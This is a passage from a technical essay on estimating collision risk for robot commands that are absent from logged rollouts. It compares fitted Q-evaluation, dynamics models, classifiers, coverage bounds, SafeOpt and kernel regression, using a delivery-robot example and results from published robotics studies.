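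The theory covers a finite number of states, each with its own estimate. If the state is a camera image, no two rollouts share a state exactly, so any pooling of data across rollouts depends on the function that the engineers fit. Cheikhi and Russo point out that the advantage of temporal-difference learning can vanish when the state description is too detailed. They also note that, with an approximating function, the standard guarantee for temporal-difference learning allows a larger final error than Monte Carlo regression reaches.

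Fitted Q-evaluation can also join parts of different rollouts. Suppose the robot from the loading bay had turned left at the doorway, while the one from the lift drove straight on and hit the frame. A new policy would leave the loading bay and drive straight on, which no rollout did. Fitted Q-evaluation predicts a cost of 1 because its target uses the new policy's command at the doorway. Monte Carlo regression predicts 0 because its only label for the loading bay comes from the run that turned left.

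The same mechanism copies prediction errors for untried commands back to earlier logged steps. In the example above, the prediction for 1.4 m/s was 0.02 when the true value was 0.30. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that error of 0.28 is still 0.23 at a logged step 20 steps before the command.

In one evaluation, errors of this kind made the estimates nearly useless. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an average correlation of 0.01 between fitted Q-evaluation scores and actual returns, for 20 policies on each of 32 tasks. Adding a penalty against overestimated rewards raised the correlation to 0.37, which is still weak. For costs, the corresponding error is an underestimate. The 20 policies for each task all came from one algorithm with different settings, so they may have been unusually hard to rank.

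### Adding up costs along imagined rollouts

Engineers can also fit a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and command. To estimate the cost return of a command, they apply it to the current state in the model, let the policy choose later commands, and add up the costs of the predicted states. If the outcomes are random, they average the totals over many runs.

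The log doesn't need to contain failures, because safe steps also show how the robot moves. If the operators know where the obstacles are, they can compute the cost of a predicted state from its position. The method can also evaluate any policy without refitting the model.

Its typical error grows with the horizon, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in one step and $L$ the factor by which the system magnifies a difference between two states per step. After $H$ steps the error is at most

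$$\varepsilon\left(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}\right)$$

With an error of 1 cm per step and $L = 1$, the predicted position could be off by 0.5 m after 50 steps. With $L = 1.05$, it could be off by 2.1 m. Random errors partly cancel, and for $L = 1$ they would typically add up to about 7 cm. But if a model always slightly overestimates how strongly the brakes work, its errors have the same direction at every step and don't cancel. The accumulated error can also move the prediction into states the model has never encountered, where $\varepsilon$ may be larger.

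### Classifying failure within a fixed time

If the operators only need a warning, they can label each step 1 if a failure occurs within the next $H$ steps and 0 otherwise, then train a classifier to predict the label. This requires few assumptions and gives a label for almost every step. But a brush against a wall gets the same label as a long scrape, and, as in Monte Carlo regression, the labels depend on the policy that produced the log.

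A short horizon $H$ gives late warnings, and a long one makes the labels harder to predict. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz varied $H$ for a critic that protects a simulated four-legged robot. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, was the best compromise. At 50 steps, the critic became too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, and the robot's reward and success rate tended to fall. Their list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it is unclear which value produced the main results. They also multiply a failure's weight by 0.95 for each step before it occurs, so a failure 25 steps away counts about a quarter as much as an immediate one.

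Predicting the time until the first failure would tell operators more than a yes-or-no prediction of failure. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) reports that predictors trained to do this from camera images learned poorly.

### When almost every label is "safe"

If four of the delivery robot's 200 rollouts end in a contact and $H$ is 25, about 100 of the 60,000 steps are labeled "unsafe". A classifier that always predicts "safe" is right on 99.8% of the steps, and training may produce a classifier that does nearly the same.

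The usual remedy is to change the proportions of safe and unsafe examples in the training data. The Florida group resamples its data until both classes are equally common. Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe examples separately and draw 80% of each training batch from the unsafe ones. This keeps the critic from forgetting old failures when an improving policy produces few new ones.

Changing the proportions distorts the predicted probabilities. Let $r$ be the share of unsafe steps in the log, $q$ their share in training, and $p$ the true failure probability in some state. A classifier that fits the resampled data perfectly outputs $\hat p$, where

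$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q/(1-q)}{r/(1-r)}$$

With equal shares of safe and unsafe examples, the last factor is about 600 for the delivery robot, and a state with a true risk of 1% gets a score of 0.86. With 80% unsafe examples, the score rises to 0.96. To correct for this, engineers can divide the odds by the same factor or recalibrate on data with the original proportions. Otherwise, they shouldn't interpret the output as a probability.

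Resampling adds no information either. To balance the delivery robot's log, each unsafe step would have to appear about 600 times as often as each safe step. If all four contacts happened at the same corner, the classifier may learn only to recognize that corner.

### Predictors that take the command as an input

To compare commands, the operators need a predictor that takes the command as an input. *Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation* (Roth, Frey and colleagues, 2025) presents one for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. It takes a sequence of ten velocity commands, half a second apart, each with a forward, sideways and turning speed. For each of those ten times, it predicts the robot's position, heading and risk of failure, up to five seconds ahead.

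The network has 1.16 million parameters. One recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item, summarizes the last half second of the robot's motion and joint readings, while convolutional layers process a height map of the surrounding ground. A second recurrent network starts from both results, reads the ten commands in order and produces a description of each future moment. From these descriptions, one output branch predicts how far the robot's velocity will differ from the command, which gives the path, and another predicts failure. The network never predicts future height maps, whereas a one-step model would have to predict them and use them as input for the next step.

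Roth and colleagues trained the model on 15 rounds of 80,000 samples each, from 10,000 simulated robots running in parallel. The first commands were random sequences that changed gradually over time. Later rounds also included sequences chosen by a planner that used the model. This is sensible because a planner searches for commands that the model predicts will work well, and random sequences may not include them. Finally, they added real recordings from pavement, snow and forest.

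On simulated terrain with stairs and ramps, the new model's predicted position was off by 0.28 m on average after five seconds. An earlier learned model, which had only a flat laser scan of its surroundings, was off by 0.44 m, and assuming that the robot follows its commands gave an error of 0.99 m. Both learned models predicted 87% of the failures, but 84% of the new model's alarms were correct, compared with 74% of the older one's. Among walls and pillars, the older model predicted more of the failures, 93% against 87%, but also raised more false alarms. In both settings, at least half of the sequences ended in failure, and the new model called about 13% of these unsafe sequences safe. On flat ground, where at most about 1% of sequences ended in failure, it predicted only a tenth of the failures and still had an accuracy of 98%. Roth and colleagues suspect that those failures were simulator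 glitches that no model could have predicted.

A planner that used this model to compare command sequences reached its goal in 88% of simulated trials among walls and pillars and in 74% on stairs and ramps. With the older model, it succeeded in 78% and 49%. Leaving the failure risk out of the planner's score reduced success by only 2.5 and 4.6 percentage points, respectively. The predicted path stops at a collision, so a sequence that runs into a wall probably already scores badly for lack of progress.

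The real recordings reduced the average position error by 30% to 34% in new tests on similar ground. But they contain no collisions, because an expert steered the robot safely throughout. The evidence on failure prediction therefore comes from simulation, and the real data could not correct the failure branch if real collisions differ from simulated ones.

In *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation*, Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) labelled untried commands. They recorded 278,518 scenes with a wheeled robot. For each scene, they generated 50 command sequences in addition to the one an expert chose, computed the path each would follow, and measured its smallest distance to any obstacle in a laser scan. This gives about 14 million labels, and because each label is a distance, it also distinguishes a near miss from a path that stays well clear of obstacles.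 The trained model needs only camera images and a sequence of 50 speeds and turning rates as input.

A robot that planned with this model collided in 7%, 3% and 0% of 30 real runs in each of three obstacle courses, compared with 37%, 23% and 70% for an earlier method. Thirty runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 9.5%. The labels also assume that the robot follows the computed path and that the obstacles stay where they are. For the delivery robot, they would show whether a path at 1.4 m/s passes too close to a wall, but not whether the brakes fade at that speed.

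Ju and colleagues compared a critic that scores only states with one that takes both the state and the command as input. The state-only critic needs a nominal simulator to predict the state that the command leads to. When strong pushes hit the robot on uneven ground, the critic with the command as input kept it upright more often, because the simulator's predictions no longer matched what happened. In one run, the safety score of the predicted state fell to about 0.5 while the score of the state that actually followed stayed close to 1, and the robot corrected its movements unnecessarily. The state-only critic did better when the commands had frequent random errors, which Ju and colleagues attribute to the other critic's direct dependence on the noisy commands.

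### One network or a world model

A predictor can estimate safety directly from past camera images, or it can use a world model to forecast what the camera will record first. In a world model, an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a forecaster predicts the later lists, and an evaluator classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe. One would expect forecasting first to help at long horizons, where a single network has to learn the motion and the safety rule together.

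The Florida group reached opposite conclusions in two studies about which design predicts better. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023) tested both designs on a simulated racing car, which had to stay on its track, and on a cart that balances a pole. The single networks did better, and the world models got worse faster as the horizon grew. The extended study of 2025 added newer architectures and a small physical car, the Donkey Car, and found that the world models did better. The table gives the F1 score of the best predictor of each kind, in percent. The score combines the share of "safe" verdicts that are correct with the share of safe cases that the predictor identifies.

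| System | Steps ahead | Best single network | Best world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 88.04 | 94.55 |
| Racing car | 120 | 80.89 | 89.35 |
| Racing car | 180 | 75.09 | 79.03 |
| Cart and pole | 10 | 99.65 | 99.65 |
| Cart and pole | 20 | 94.45 | 99.11 |
| Cart and pole | 30 | 95.21 | 95.21 |
| Donkey Car | 30 | 88.99 | 88.18 |
| Donkey Car | 60 | 83.73 | 83.73 |
| Donkey Car | 90 | 77.18 | 77.18 |

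The world models do clearly better than the single networks on the racing car and at one horizon of the cart and pole. They do slightly worse in one comparison and tie to the second decimal in the other four. So many ties between different networks are surprising and cast some doubt on those entries. On the racing car, the world models' advantage at 120 and 180 steps comes entirely from one architecture, which compresses images into a fixed set of codes and forecasts them with a transformer. Without it, the single networks would do better at both horizons, as they did in 2023. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and a world model probably helps only if its forecaster is good enough.

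Neither design predicts reliably far into the future. At 180 steps ahead on the racing car, every predictor misclassified at least 34% of the unsafe cases as safe, despite 240,000 training samples.

Part of the problem is that forecast images are distorted, while the evaluator was trained on real ones. Mao and colleagues address this with domain adaptation, which adjusts the evaluator to forecast images without labels. The method makes several altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and averages the evaluator's predictions on them. It then changes the evaluator slightly to make the average prediction more confident.

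On strongly distorted images, the share of unsafe cases that the evaluator called safe fell from 53% to 7% for the racing car, from 22% to 17% for the cart and pole, and from 18% to 9% for the Donkey Car. Mao and colleagues call these errors false positives because "safe" is their positive class. On ordinary images, the share rose by less than one percentage point in all three. Each distorted set had only 500 images, but the improvement for the racing car is far too large to be due to chance.

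Domain adaptation makes the evaluator better at judging blurred images, but it can't correct a forecast that shows the car in the wrong place. Mao and colleagues similarly distinguish distorted images of familiar motion from unfamiliar motion, which an untried command can easily cause.

In the 2023 study, predictors trained on data from several controllers, with the commands as an additional input, were about as accurate as predictors trained for one controller, at least when the predictors were single networks.

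### Which method suits 200 rollouts

Monte Carlo regression is a reasonable choice when one command determines the whole run, as a set of controller gains does. The operators then have 200 labels that contain no error from other predictions, although 200 is few if there are six gains to vary. Fitted Q-evaluation makes better use of the log when the rollouts often cross, as in a building with a few corridors and doorways, and the new policy mostly chooses logged commands. A classifier suits an emergency stop that only has to act a second before a failure, if the log contains enough failures.

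The case for a dynamics model is strongest when the log is short and nearly all of it is safe. For example, the robot detects the low box too late at 1.4 m/s. If no slow run touched the box, every label there is zero, and nothing in the data would lead the other three methods to predict anything else at the higher speed. A model that describes braking with the right physical formula can learn the deceleration from the slow runs and calculate that the robot won't stop in time. A neural network fitted to the same runs may get the stopping distance wrong because it has no such formula.

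## When a prediction carries over to an unobserved command

Every method in the previous section can predict a cost for 1.4 m/s. A log of slower runs cannot show whether that prediction is right, because robots that behave differently only at higher speeds would produce the same log.

### Two robots with the same log

Two delivery robots could behave identically up to 1.2 m/s, while at 1.4 m/s one never collides and the other always does. Both are equally likely to produce any given log of slow runs, so a method that uses only the log predicts the same collision probability $q$ at 1.4 m/s for both. Its error is $q$ for the safe robot and $1-q$ for the unsafe one, so it is at least 0.5 for one of them. As in Young's proof with the hidden coin, more slow rollouts would not help.

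Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, use such twins to prove a limit on learning from logs. Their systems have rewards instead of costs. A run ends at one of two places, A or B, where the learner picks a last command. In the logged runs this command is always $z$, and the twins differ only in the rewards for $x$ and $y$.

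| Place | Last command | Payoff in one twin | Payoff in the other | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | 1 | −2 | no |
| A | $y$ | −2 | 1 | no |
| A | $z$ | 0 | 0 | yes |
| B | $x$ | 0 | −2 | no |
| B | $y$ | −2 | 0 | no |
| B | $z$ | 1 | 1 | yes |

Any given dataset has the same probability under both twins. If the twins are equally likely, choosing $x$ or $y$ at A gives an average payoff of $(1-2)/2 = -0.5$, while choosing $z$ gives 0. Liu and colleagues prove that a learner can never raise its expected payoff by choosing $x$ or $y$, however much data it has.

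Two systems can have the same costs for every command tried but different costs for an untried one. Predicting the untried command's cost therefore requires an assumption that rules out one of the systems. Engineers usually make an assumption about the data, how smoothly the cost varies, or how the system moves.

### Coverage

Let $d^\pi(s,u)$ be the share of its steps that a new policy spends in state $s$ with command $u$, and $\mu(s,u)$ the share of such steps in the log. The coverage of the policy is the largest ratio between them:

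$$C^\pi = \max_{s,u} \frac{d^\pi(s,u)}{\mu(s,u)}$$

If a sharp left in a doorway makes up 2% of the new policy's steps but 0.1% of the log, the ratio there is 20. The ratio limits how much worse a predictor can get when the policy changes. Let $e(s,u)$ be its error. Then

$$\sum_{s,u} d^\pi e^2 = \sum_{s,u} \frac{d^\pi}{\mu}\,\mu\, e^2 \le C^\pi \sum_{s,u} \mu\, e^2$$

The mean squared error grows by a factor of at most $C^\pi$, and the root-mean-square error by at most $\sqrt{C^\pi}$. With a ratio of 20, a root-mean-square error of 0.02 on new data from the same distribution as the log could rise to about 0.09 under the new policy. For a command that never appears in the log, $\mu$ is zero and the ratio is infinite, so the bound no longer limits the error.

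This ratio covers a single step, whereas importance weighting multiplies one ratio per step and so needs far more data. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that if the new policy is at most $C_A$ times as likely as the old one to pick any command, the error bound for $n$ rollouts of $H$ steps grows with $\sqrt{C_A^H/n}$. Over the delivery robot's 300 steps, even $C_A = 1.05$ gives $C_A^H \approx 2.3$ million. They illustrate this inefficiency with a system that has one state and two commands, logged by choosing commands at random. A moderate log is enough to evaluate any policy in this system, yet the weights for a policy that always picks the same command reach $2^H$. Methods such as fitted Q-evaluation avoid this problem in this example because every sequence of commands passes through the same state.

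Good coverage of the best policy is not enough to find it, however. In the systems that Liu and colleagues built, the learner first picks $u$ or $v$. One of them leads to A and the other to B, and both are common in the log. The best policy goes to B and picks $z$, and its coverage is 2. But the learner has only separate steps, and between the first choice and the last the run passes through one of $2m$ intermediate states. To find out where $u$ leads, the learner has to see the same intermediate state twice, or else notice that the better choice pays $\Delta$ more on average at the first step. With $n$ logged steps of each kind, the expected shortfall is at least

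$$\tfrac12(1+\Delta)\left(1 - \frac{6n^2}{m} - 4\sqrt{n}\,\Delta\right)$$

provided that $m \ge 4n^2$. For $n = 200$, $\Delta = 0.001$ and ten million for $m$, this is 0.46, when the best policy earns 1.5 and a coin toss between $u$ and $v$ loses 0.50. Knowing what $x$ and $y$ pay would make the problem harmless, since A would then be worth as much as B. So the untried commands do damage even though the best policy never uses them. Complete rollouts would reveal the link in this example, but Liu and colleagues extend the result to them with a longer construction.

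Operators could also start from an imperfect predictor and correct it with new runs. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, note that a pretrained value function may be precise for starting states that its data cover and badly wrong for others. They prove that, in the worst case, even a function that is close to the truth everywhere may reduce the number of new episodes needed by no more than a constant factor. This worst case arises when the operators want a policy whose gap from the best one is much smaller than the function's error, so an imprecise predictor may still help when they can accept a larger gap.

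An infinite ratio doesn't always rule out a prediction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) gives an example with one step and three commands in which the ratio is infinite and a weaker coverage condition still holds. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) likewise defines coverage by the features that describe a command instead of the command itself. A simple case shows why this can work. If the expected cost is a straight line in speed, its values at 0.6 and 1.0 m/s determine the value at 1.4:

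$$Q(1.4) = 2\,Q(1.0) - Q(0.6)$$

An error of up to 0.01 in each measured value becomes an error of up to 0.03 in the prediction. The prediction also assumes a straight line, and this assumption fails for the low box.

### Smoothness

A weaker assumption is that the cost can't change too fast. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its values at two commands never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between them. For an untried command $u$ and any logged command $u_i$, this gives $Q(u) \le Q(u_i) + L\|u-u_i\|$. Since this holds for every logged command, we can take the lowest of these bounds:

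$$Q(u) \le \min_i \left[\,Q(u_i) + L\,\|u - u_i\|\,\right]$$

When costs rise with distance from the log, the lowest bound usually comes from the nearest logged command. Suppose the collision probability at 1.0 m/s is 0.02. With $L = 0.5$ per m/s, it is at most $0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.22$ at 1.4 m/s. With $L = 2.5$, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. If the true value is 0.30, as in the earlier example, $L = 0.5$ was too low, and the slow runs may contain no sign of it. (In practice $Q(u_i)$ is itself an estimate, so the operators should use an upper confidence limit for it.)

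If the sensors always detect the low box from exactly 0.8 m, the cost jumps at 1.26 m/s and no finite $L$ is right. If instead the detection range varies evenly between 0.75 and 0.85 m, the collision probability climbs from 0 at 1.22 m/s to 1 at 1.30 m/s, with a slope of up to 13 per m/s. Operators who know this and accept a 5% collision risk can work upwards from 1.0 m/s. If 299 clean runs show that one speed has a risk below 1%, the next speed can be at most $0.04/13$, or 0.003 m/s, faster. Reaching 1.22 m/s takes about 72 such steps and 21,500 runs. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes more generally that a worst-case constant fixed in advance is typically so large that it prevents expansion to new commands.

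Predicting a smoother quantity can help a lot. The stopping distance $v^2/2$ has a slope of at most 1.4 m per m/s over this range. The measured stopping distance at 1.0 m/s is 0.5 m, so the same bound gives at most 1.06 m at 1.4 m/s, close to the true 0.98 m. It also shows that the robot stops within 0.75 m at every speed up to 1.18 m/s, without any runs above 1.0 m/s. These bounds hold only if the brakes don't fade, since fading would make the slope steeper.

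### Known structure of the dynamics

If the operators know the form of the equations of motion, a few measurements can be enough to predict the results of commands far from any in the log. For example, if slow runs determine the deceleration in the braking formula to within 5%, the predicted stopping distance from 1.4 m/s is between 0.93 and 1.03 m, which exceeds the sensors' 0.8 m range.

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) works out how to make such measurements without leaving a safe region. This is impossible without assumptions, because for any starting point, some conceivable dynamics would carry the system out of the region. The paper therefore starts with a set $U_0$ of possible dynamics. After $k$ measurements, $U_k$ contains the dynamics that agree with all the data, and the safe set $S_k$ contains the starting states from which every system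 in $U_k$ stays inside the region. Each measurement can shrink $U_k$ and enlarge $S_k$.

Their sharpest results are for linear systems, in which the next state is an unknown matrix $A$ times the current one. With $n$ state variables, $n$ linearly independent starting states $x_i$ and their successors $y_i$ determine the matrix as $A = YX^{-1}$, where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the $x_i$ and $y_i$. Whenever safe learning is possible, it takes at most $n$ one-step measurements. Under mild conditions, $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ two-step runs or a single run of unlimited length also suffice.

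One of their examples has two state variables that must both stay between 1 and 3. The possible matrices are

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{bmatrix}, \qquad a,d \in [1,2], \quad b,c \in [0,1]$$

At first, the only safe start is (1, 1). Any other start in the region could take one of the variables above 3. From (1, 1) the true system moves to (1, 2), so the operators learn that $a=1$, $b=0$ and $c+d=2$. Before this measurement, a start at (2, 1) could have led to a first coordinate of 5. Now neither coordinate can exceed 3 from that start, so it is safe. The system moves from (2, 1) to (2, 3), which gives $2c+d=3$, so $c=d=1$ and the matrix is known. A plan fixed in advance could not have identified the matrix, because it could safely use only (1, 1).

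These counts hold when measurements are exact and the system is linear. Ahmadi and colleagues can also compute safe starts with bounded noise or a bounded nonlinear part, but noisy measurements no longer identify the matrix exactly. Data from safe starts can't reveal a mistake in the assumed structure that only affects states outside the data. For example, if every run stays below 1.2 m/s, the data can't show that the brakes fade above that speed.

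### Growing a set of safe commands

When the equations are unknown, engineers can still expand a safe set if the cost varies smoothly with the command. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this for settings such as controller gains. It starts from at least one setting known to be safe and fits a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives a prediction $\mu(u)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(u)$ for every setting $u$. In terms of a cost with limit $d$, it admits a new setting $u'$ if some setting $u$ in the safe set satisfies

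$$\mu(u) + \beta\sigma(u) + L\,\|u-u'\| \le d$$

where $\beta$ sets how cautious the bound is. This is the Lipschitz bound with an upper confidence limit in place of the exact cost. SafeOpt then considers the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one with the largest uncertainty. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends it to several safety limits at once for tuning robots, and *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) removes $L$ and relies on the Gaussian process alone.

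Methods such as SafeOpt can only reach settings connected to the start. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes SafeOpt's target as the set obtained by repeatedly adding settings that the Lipschitz condition guarantees are safe, until no more can be added. If a controller is safe with low gains and with high gains but not in between, a search that starts from low gains never finds the high ones.

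Its guarantee is also hard to obtain in practice. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations replaced the theoretically justified $\beta$ with a rule of thumb, usually 2, which forfeits the guarantee. A valid $\beta$ requires an upper limit on the function's norm. The norm grows when the function is larger or changes more abruptly than expected from the kernel, which measures how similar two settings are. Fiedler et al. argue that engineers currently have no way to derive such a limit from what they know about a machine, and in their simulations an invalid limit led to significant safety violations. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that a limit that is too high makes the search overly cautious, while one that is too low may make it unsafe.

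*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) computes an over-estimate of the norm from data and proves safety guarantees for the resulting algorithm. The argument from identical logs applies to these guarantees too. They must rest on an assumption, because slow runs can't rule out a function that becomes steep only at higher speeds.

Fiedler and colleagues propose judging safety only from a known Lipschitz constant and a known limit on measurement noise, and using the Gaussian process only to choose the next trial. This would suit the robot's stopping distance but not the collision probability. A single run either collides or doesn't, so one observation can differ from the probability by almost 1. With a noise limit that large, the rule would admit no new commands.

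### Predicting the safety of any control

SafeOpt learns one score per setting. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, learn where the system will be at each moment, and from this the probability that it is safe, for any control, tried or not. A control here is a full plan or controller described by $m$ parameters $\theta$. The system moves in continuous time under random disturbances, and its safety level is

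$$s(\theta,t) = P(\text{the state is in the safe region at time } t)$$

They call a control safe up to time $T$ if this level is at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every moment until then. This is weaker than requiring a run to stay safe the whole time with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Suppose each run briefly leaves the safe region during one of ten time slots, with a tenth of the runs doing so in each slot. The safety level never falls below 0.9, yet every run is unsafe at some point. The two conditions are equivalent if a failure ends the run and the system counts as unsafe from then on.

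The method tries a control $\theta_i$ in $Q$ independent rollouts, estimates the distribution of states at a time $t_i$, and computes the share $\hat s_i$ that lies in the safe region. After $N$ such trials, it predicts the level for any other control and time by kernel ridge regression:

$$\hat s_N(\theta,t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\hat s_i, \qquad\text{where}\quad (K + N\lambda I)\,w = k(\theta,t)$$

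The prediction is a weighted sum of the measured levels. To find the weights $w$, the method solves the equation on the right, in which $k(\theta,t)$ lists the similarity of the new point to each tried one, $K$ contains the similarities among the tried points, and $\lambda$ controls how much the fit smooths over noise. The same quantities give a predictive variance:

$$\sigma_N^2(\theta,t) = k\big((\theta,t),(\theta,t)\big) - w^\top k(\theta,t)$$

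The variance is small near tried points and rises to its maximum far from them. It depends on where the trials were, not on the measured levels.

A new control is admitted up to time $T$ only if its lower confidence bound is high enough at every moment:

$$\inf_{t\le T}\left[\hat s_N(\theta,t) - \beta\,\sigma_N(\theta,t)\right] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

A second model of the same form predicts the probability that the run ends where the operators can reset the system, and its prediction must pass a similar test. The method next tries the admitted point with the largest $\sigma_N$. It stops when no admitted point has a $\sigma_N$ above a chosen value $\eta$.

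Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that the true level differs from the prediction by at most $\beta\sigma_N$ everywhere if, for $\lambda = 1/N$,

$$\beta = \sqrt N\,\max_i|\hat s_i - s_i| + \|s\|$$

The last term is again the norm of an unknown function. They regard a limit on this norm as reasonable prior knowledge and suggest an over-estimate when no limit is known, which is safe but slows exploration. The first term determines how many rollouts each control needs. To keep it below 1 after 1,000 trials, every measured level must be within 0.032 of the true level. If the operators estimate each level as the fraction of rollouts that were safe, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 5,300 rollouts per control for 95% confidence that all 1,000 levels are this accurate.

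Their main theorem makes three assumptions. The operators know at least one safe control and at least one from which they can reset the system, and the density of the state varies smoothly with the control, the time and the state. The smoothness is measured by $\nu$, roughly the number of derivatives that exist, which must exceed half of the larger of $n$ and $m+1$, where $n$ is the number of state variables. With enough rollouts per control, the theorem then guarantees with high probability that every control tried is safe by the definition above and that the search stops after a number of trials of order

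$$N \sim \eta^{-(2+(m+1)/\nu)}$$

with an exponent that can be arbitrarily close to this one. At that point, predictions for all admitted controls are accurate to within a constant times $\eta$. The number of rollouts per control must grow roughly as $N^{(2\nu+n)/(2\nu-n)}$.

For four state variables, two control parameters and $\nu = 7$, halving $\eta$ multiplies the number of trials by about 5 and the rollouts per trial by about 21, so the total number of rollouts grows about 110-fold. This growth rate is for a number of rollouts that is sufficient, and fewer may be enough in practice. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so the operators can't use it to determine whether 200 rollouts are enough. Its accuracy guarantee also covers only controls in the admitted set. The formula gives a prediction for every control, but far from the trials $\beta\sigma_N$ is at least as large as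 any value the function can take, so the bound gives no information there.

### What happened in two dimensions

Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that moves in a plane. The vehicle must stay in a square extending 10 units from the centre in each direction, and finish within 2.5 units of the centre. Random disturbances are strongest around the point (5, 5). A control consists of two directions, each held for three units of time, after which a fixed controller steers the vehicle home. The method started from one control known to be safe and ran for 1,000 iterations at each of four thresholds, using 200 simulated paths to estimate each control's safety. This took about 200,000 rollouts per threshold, a thousand times as many as in the delivery robot's log.

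They then compared the predicted safety levels of 1,000 randomly chosen controls with estimates from 100 fresh simulations each.

| Permitted risk $\varepsilon$ | Mean squared error of predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7010 |
| 0.3 | 0.5217 |
| 0.5 | 0.3736 |
| no threshold | 0.0023 |

Without a threshold, the method could try controls everywhere, so nearly every test control was close to one it had tried. An error of 0.0023 is about the smallest this test can detect, because the reference values are estimated from 100 simulations and have a variance of up to 0.0025. With a permitted risk of 0.1, the trials stayed in a limited region around the first control. Brogat-Motte and colleagues attribute the larger error to this narrower coverage, and note that controls close to the threshold act as bottlenecks that can stop exploration altogether.

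Narrow coverage alone doesn't explain an error as large as 0.70, though. Predicting 0.5 for every control would give an error of at most 0.25. If the predictions lay between 0 and 1, they must have been wrong by more than 0.5 for at least 60% of the test controls. The regression formula may explain this, although Brogat-Motte and colleagues do not discuss it. When a control is far from all the tried ones, the similarities in $k(\theta,t)$ all approach zero, and so does the prediction. Most controls in this test were probably safe, since even an undisturbed drive in one direction takes the vehicle only about as far as the boundary before it turns back. The model would then have predicted a safety level near 0 for many controls whose true level was near 1.

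If so, most of the error consists of false alarms. An operator who relied on the strict model would reject many good controls but rarely accept a bad one. The large error is therefore compatible with the safety guarantee, and the average error over all controls is a poor measure of how well the model serves its purpose.

### When zero means "no cost"

The same fallback becomes dangerous if the engineers fit a cost instead of a safety probability. Suppose the delivery robot has been tried only at 1.0 m/s, where 98% of runs were safe. Take a Gaussian kernel with a length scale of 0.1 m/s,

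$$k(u,u') = \exp\left(-\frac{(u-u')^2}{2\times 0.1^2}\right)$$

and set $\lambda$ to zero. With a single tried speed, the prediction is the measured value times $k(u,1.0)$. The engineers can code the same runs as a safety probability of 0.98 or as a failure probability of 0.02.

| Speed (m/s) | Similarity to 1.0 m/s | Predicted probability of safety | Predicted probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
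| 1.0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.012 |
| 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| 1.4 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.000007 |

At 1.4 m/s, the first model predicts almost certain failure and the second almost certain safety. Both use the same kernel and the same rollouts, which provide no evidence about that speed. The second model predicts that the robot gets safer as it goes faster. A cost return behaves like the failure probability because a value of zero also means no harm.

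Subtracting the average logged cost before the fit and adding it back afterwards doesn't solve the problem. The prediction then falls back to that average, which is low if the operators were careful. A safer choice is to fall back to a high cost $B$, such as the largest possible one, by fitting the differences from it. With $y$ for the vector of measured costs, this gives

$$\hat Q(u) = B + k(u)^\top (K+N\lambda I)^{-1}(y - B)$$

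where $B$ is subtracted from every measured cost. This is a simple form of pessimism.

Adding $\beta\sigma$ to the prediction also helps, but only if $\beta$ suits the scale of the costs. With this kernel, $\sigma$ can't exceed 1, and a function's norm is at least as large as its largest value. If the true cost return at 1.4 m/s is 6 steps of contact, a valid $\beta$ must be at least 6. With the usual value of 2, the upper bound at that speed would be about 2, a third of the true cost.

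## How prediction error grows with dimension

Most of the examples so far varied one number, the robot's speed. A real safety predictor also uses the rest of the robot's state, and some predictors start from a camera image with thousands of pixels. Every extra input makes it less likely that the log contains a case close to the one operators ask about.

### Why neighbours become distant

Suppose each of $d$ inputs ranges from 0 to 1, and the 60,000 logged steps are spread evenly over all combinations of inputs. A cube that contains one logged step on average has a volume of 1/60,000, so its side is $60{,}000^{-1/d}$. That is 0.4% of each input's range for two inputs, 6% for four, 33% for ten and 63% for 24. Halving the cube's side while still containing one step on average takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is 4 times as much for two inputs and about 17 million times as much for 24.

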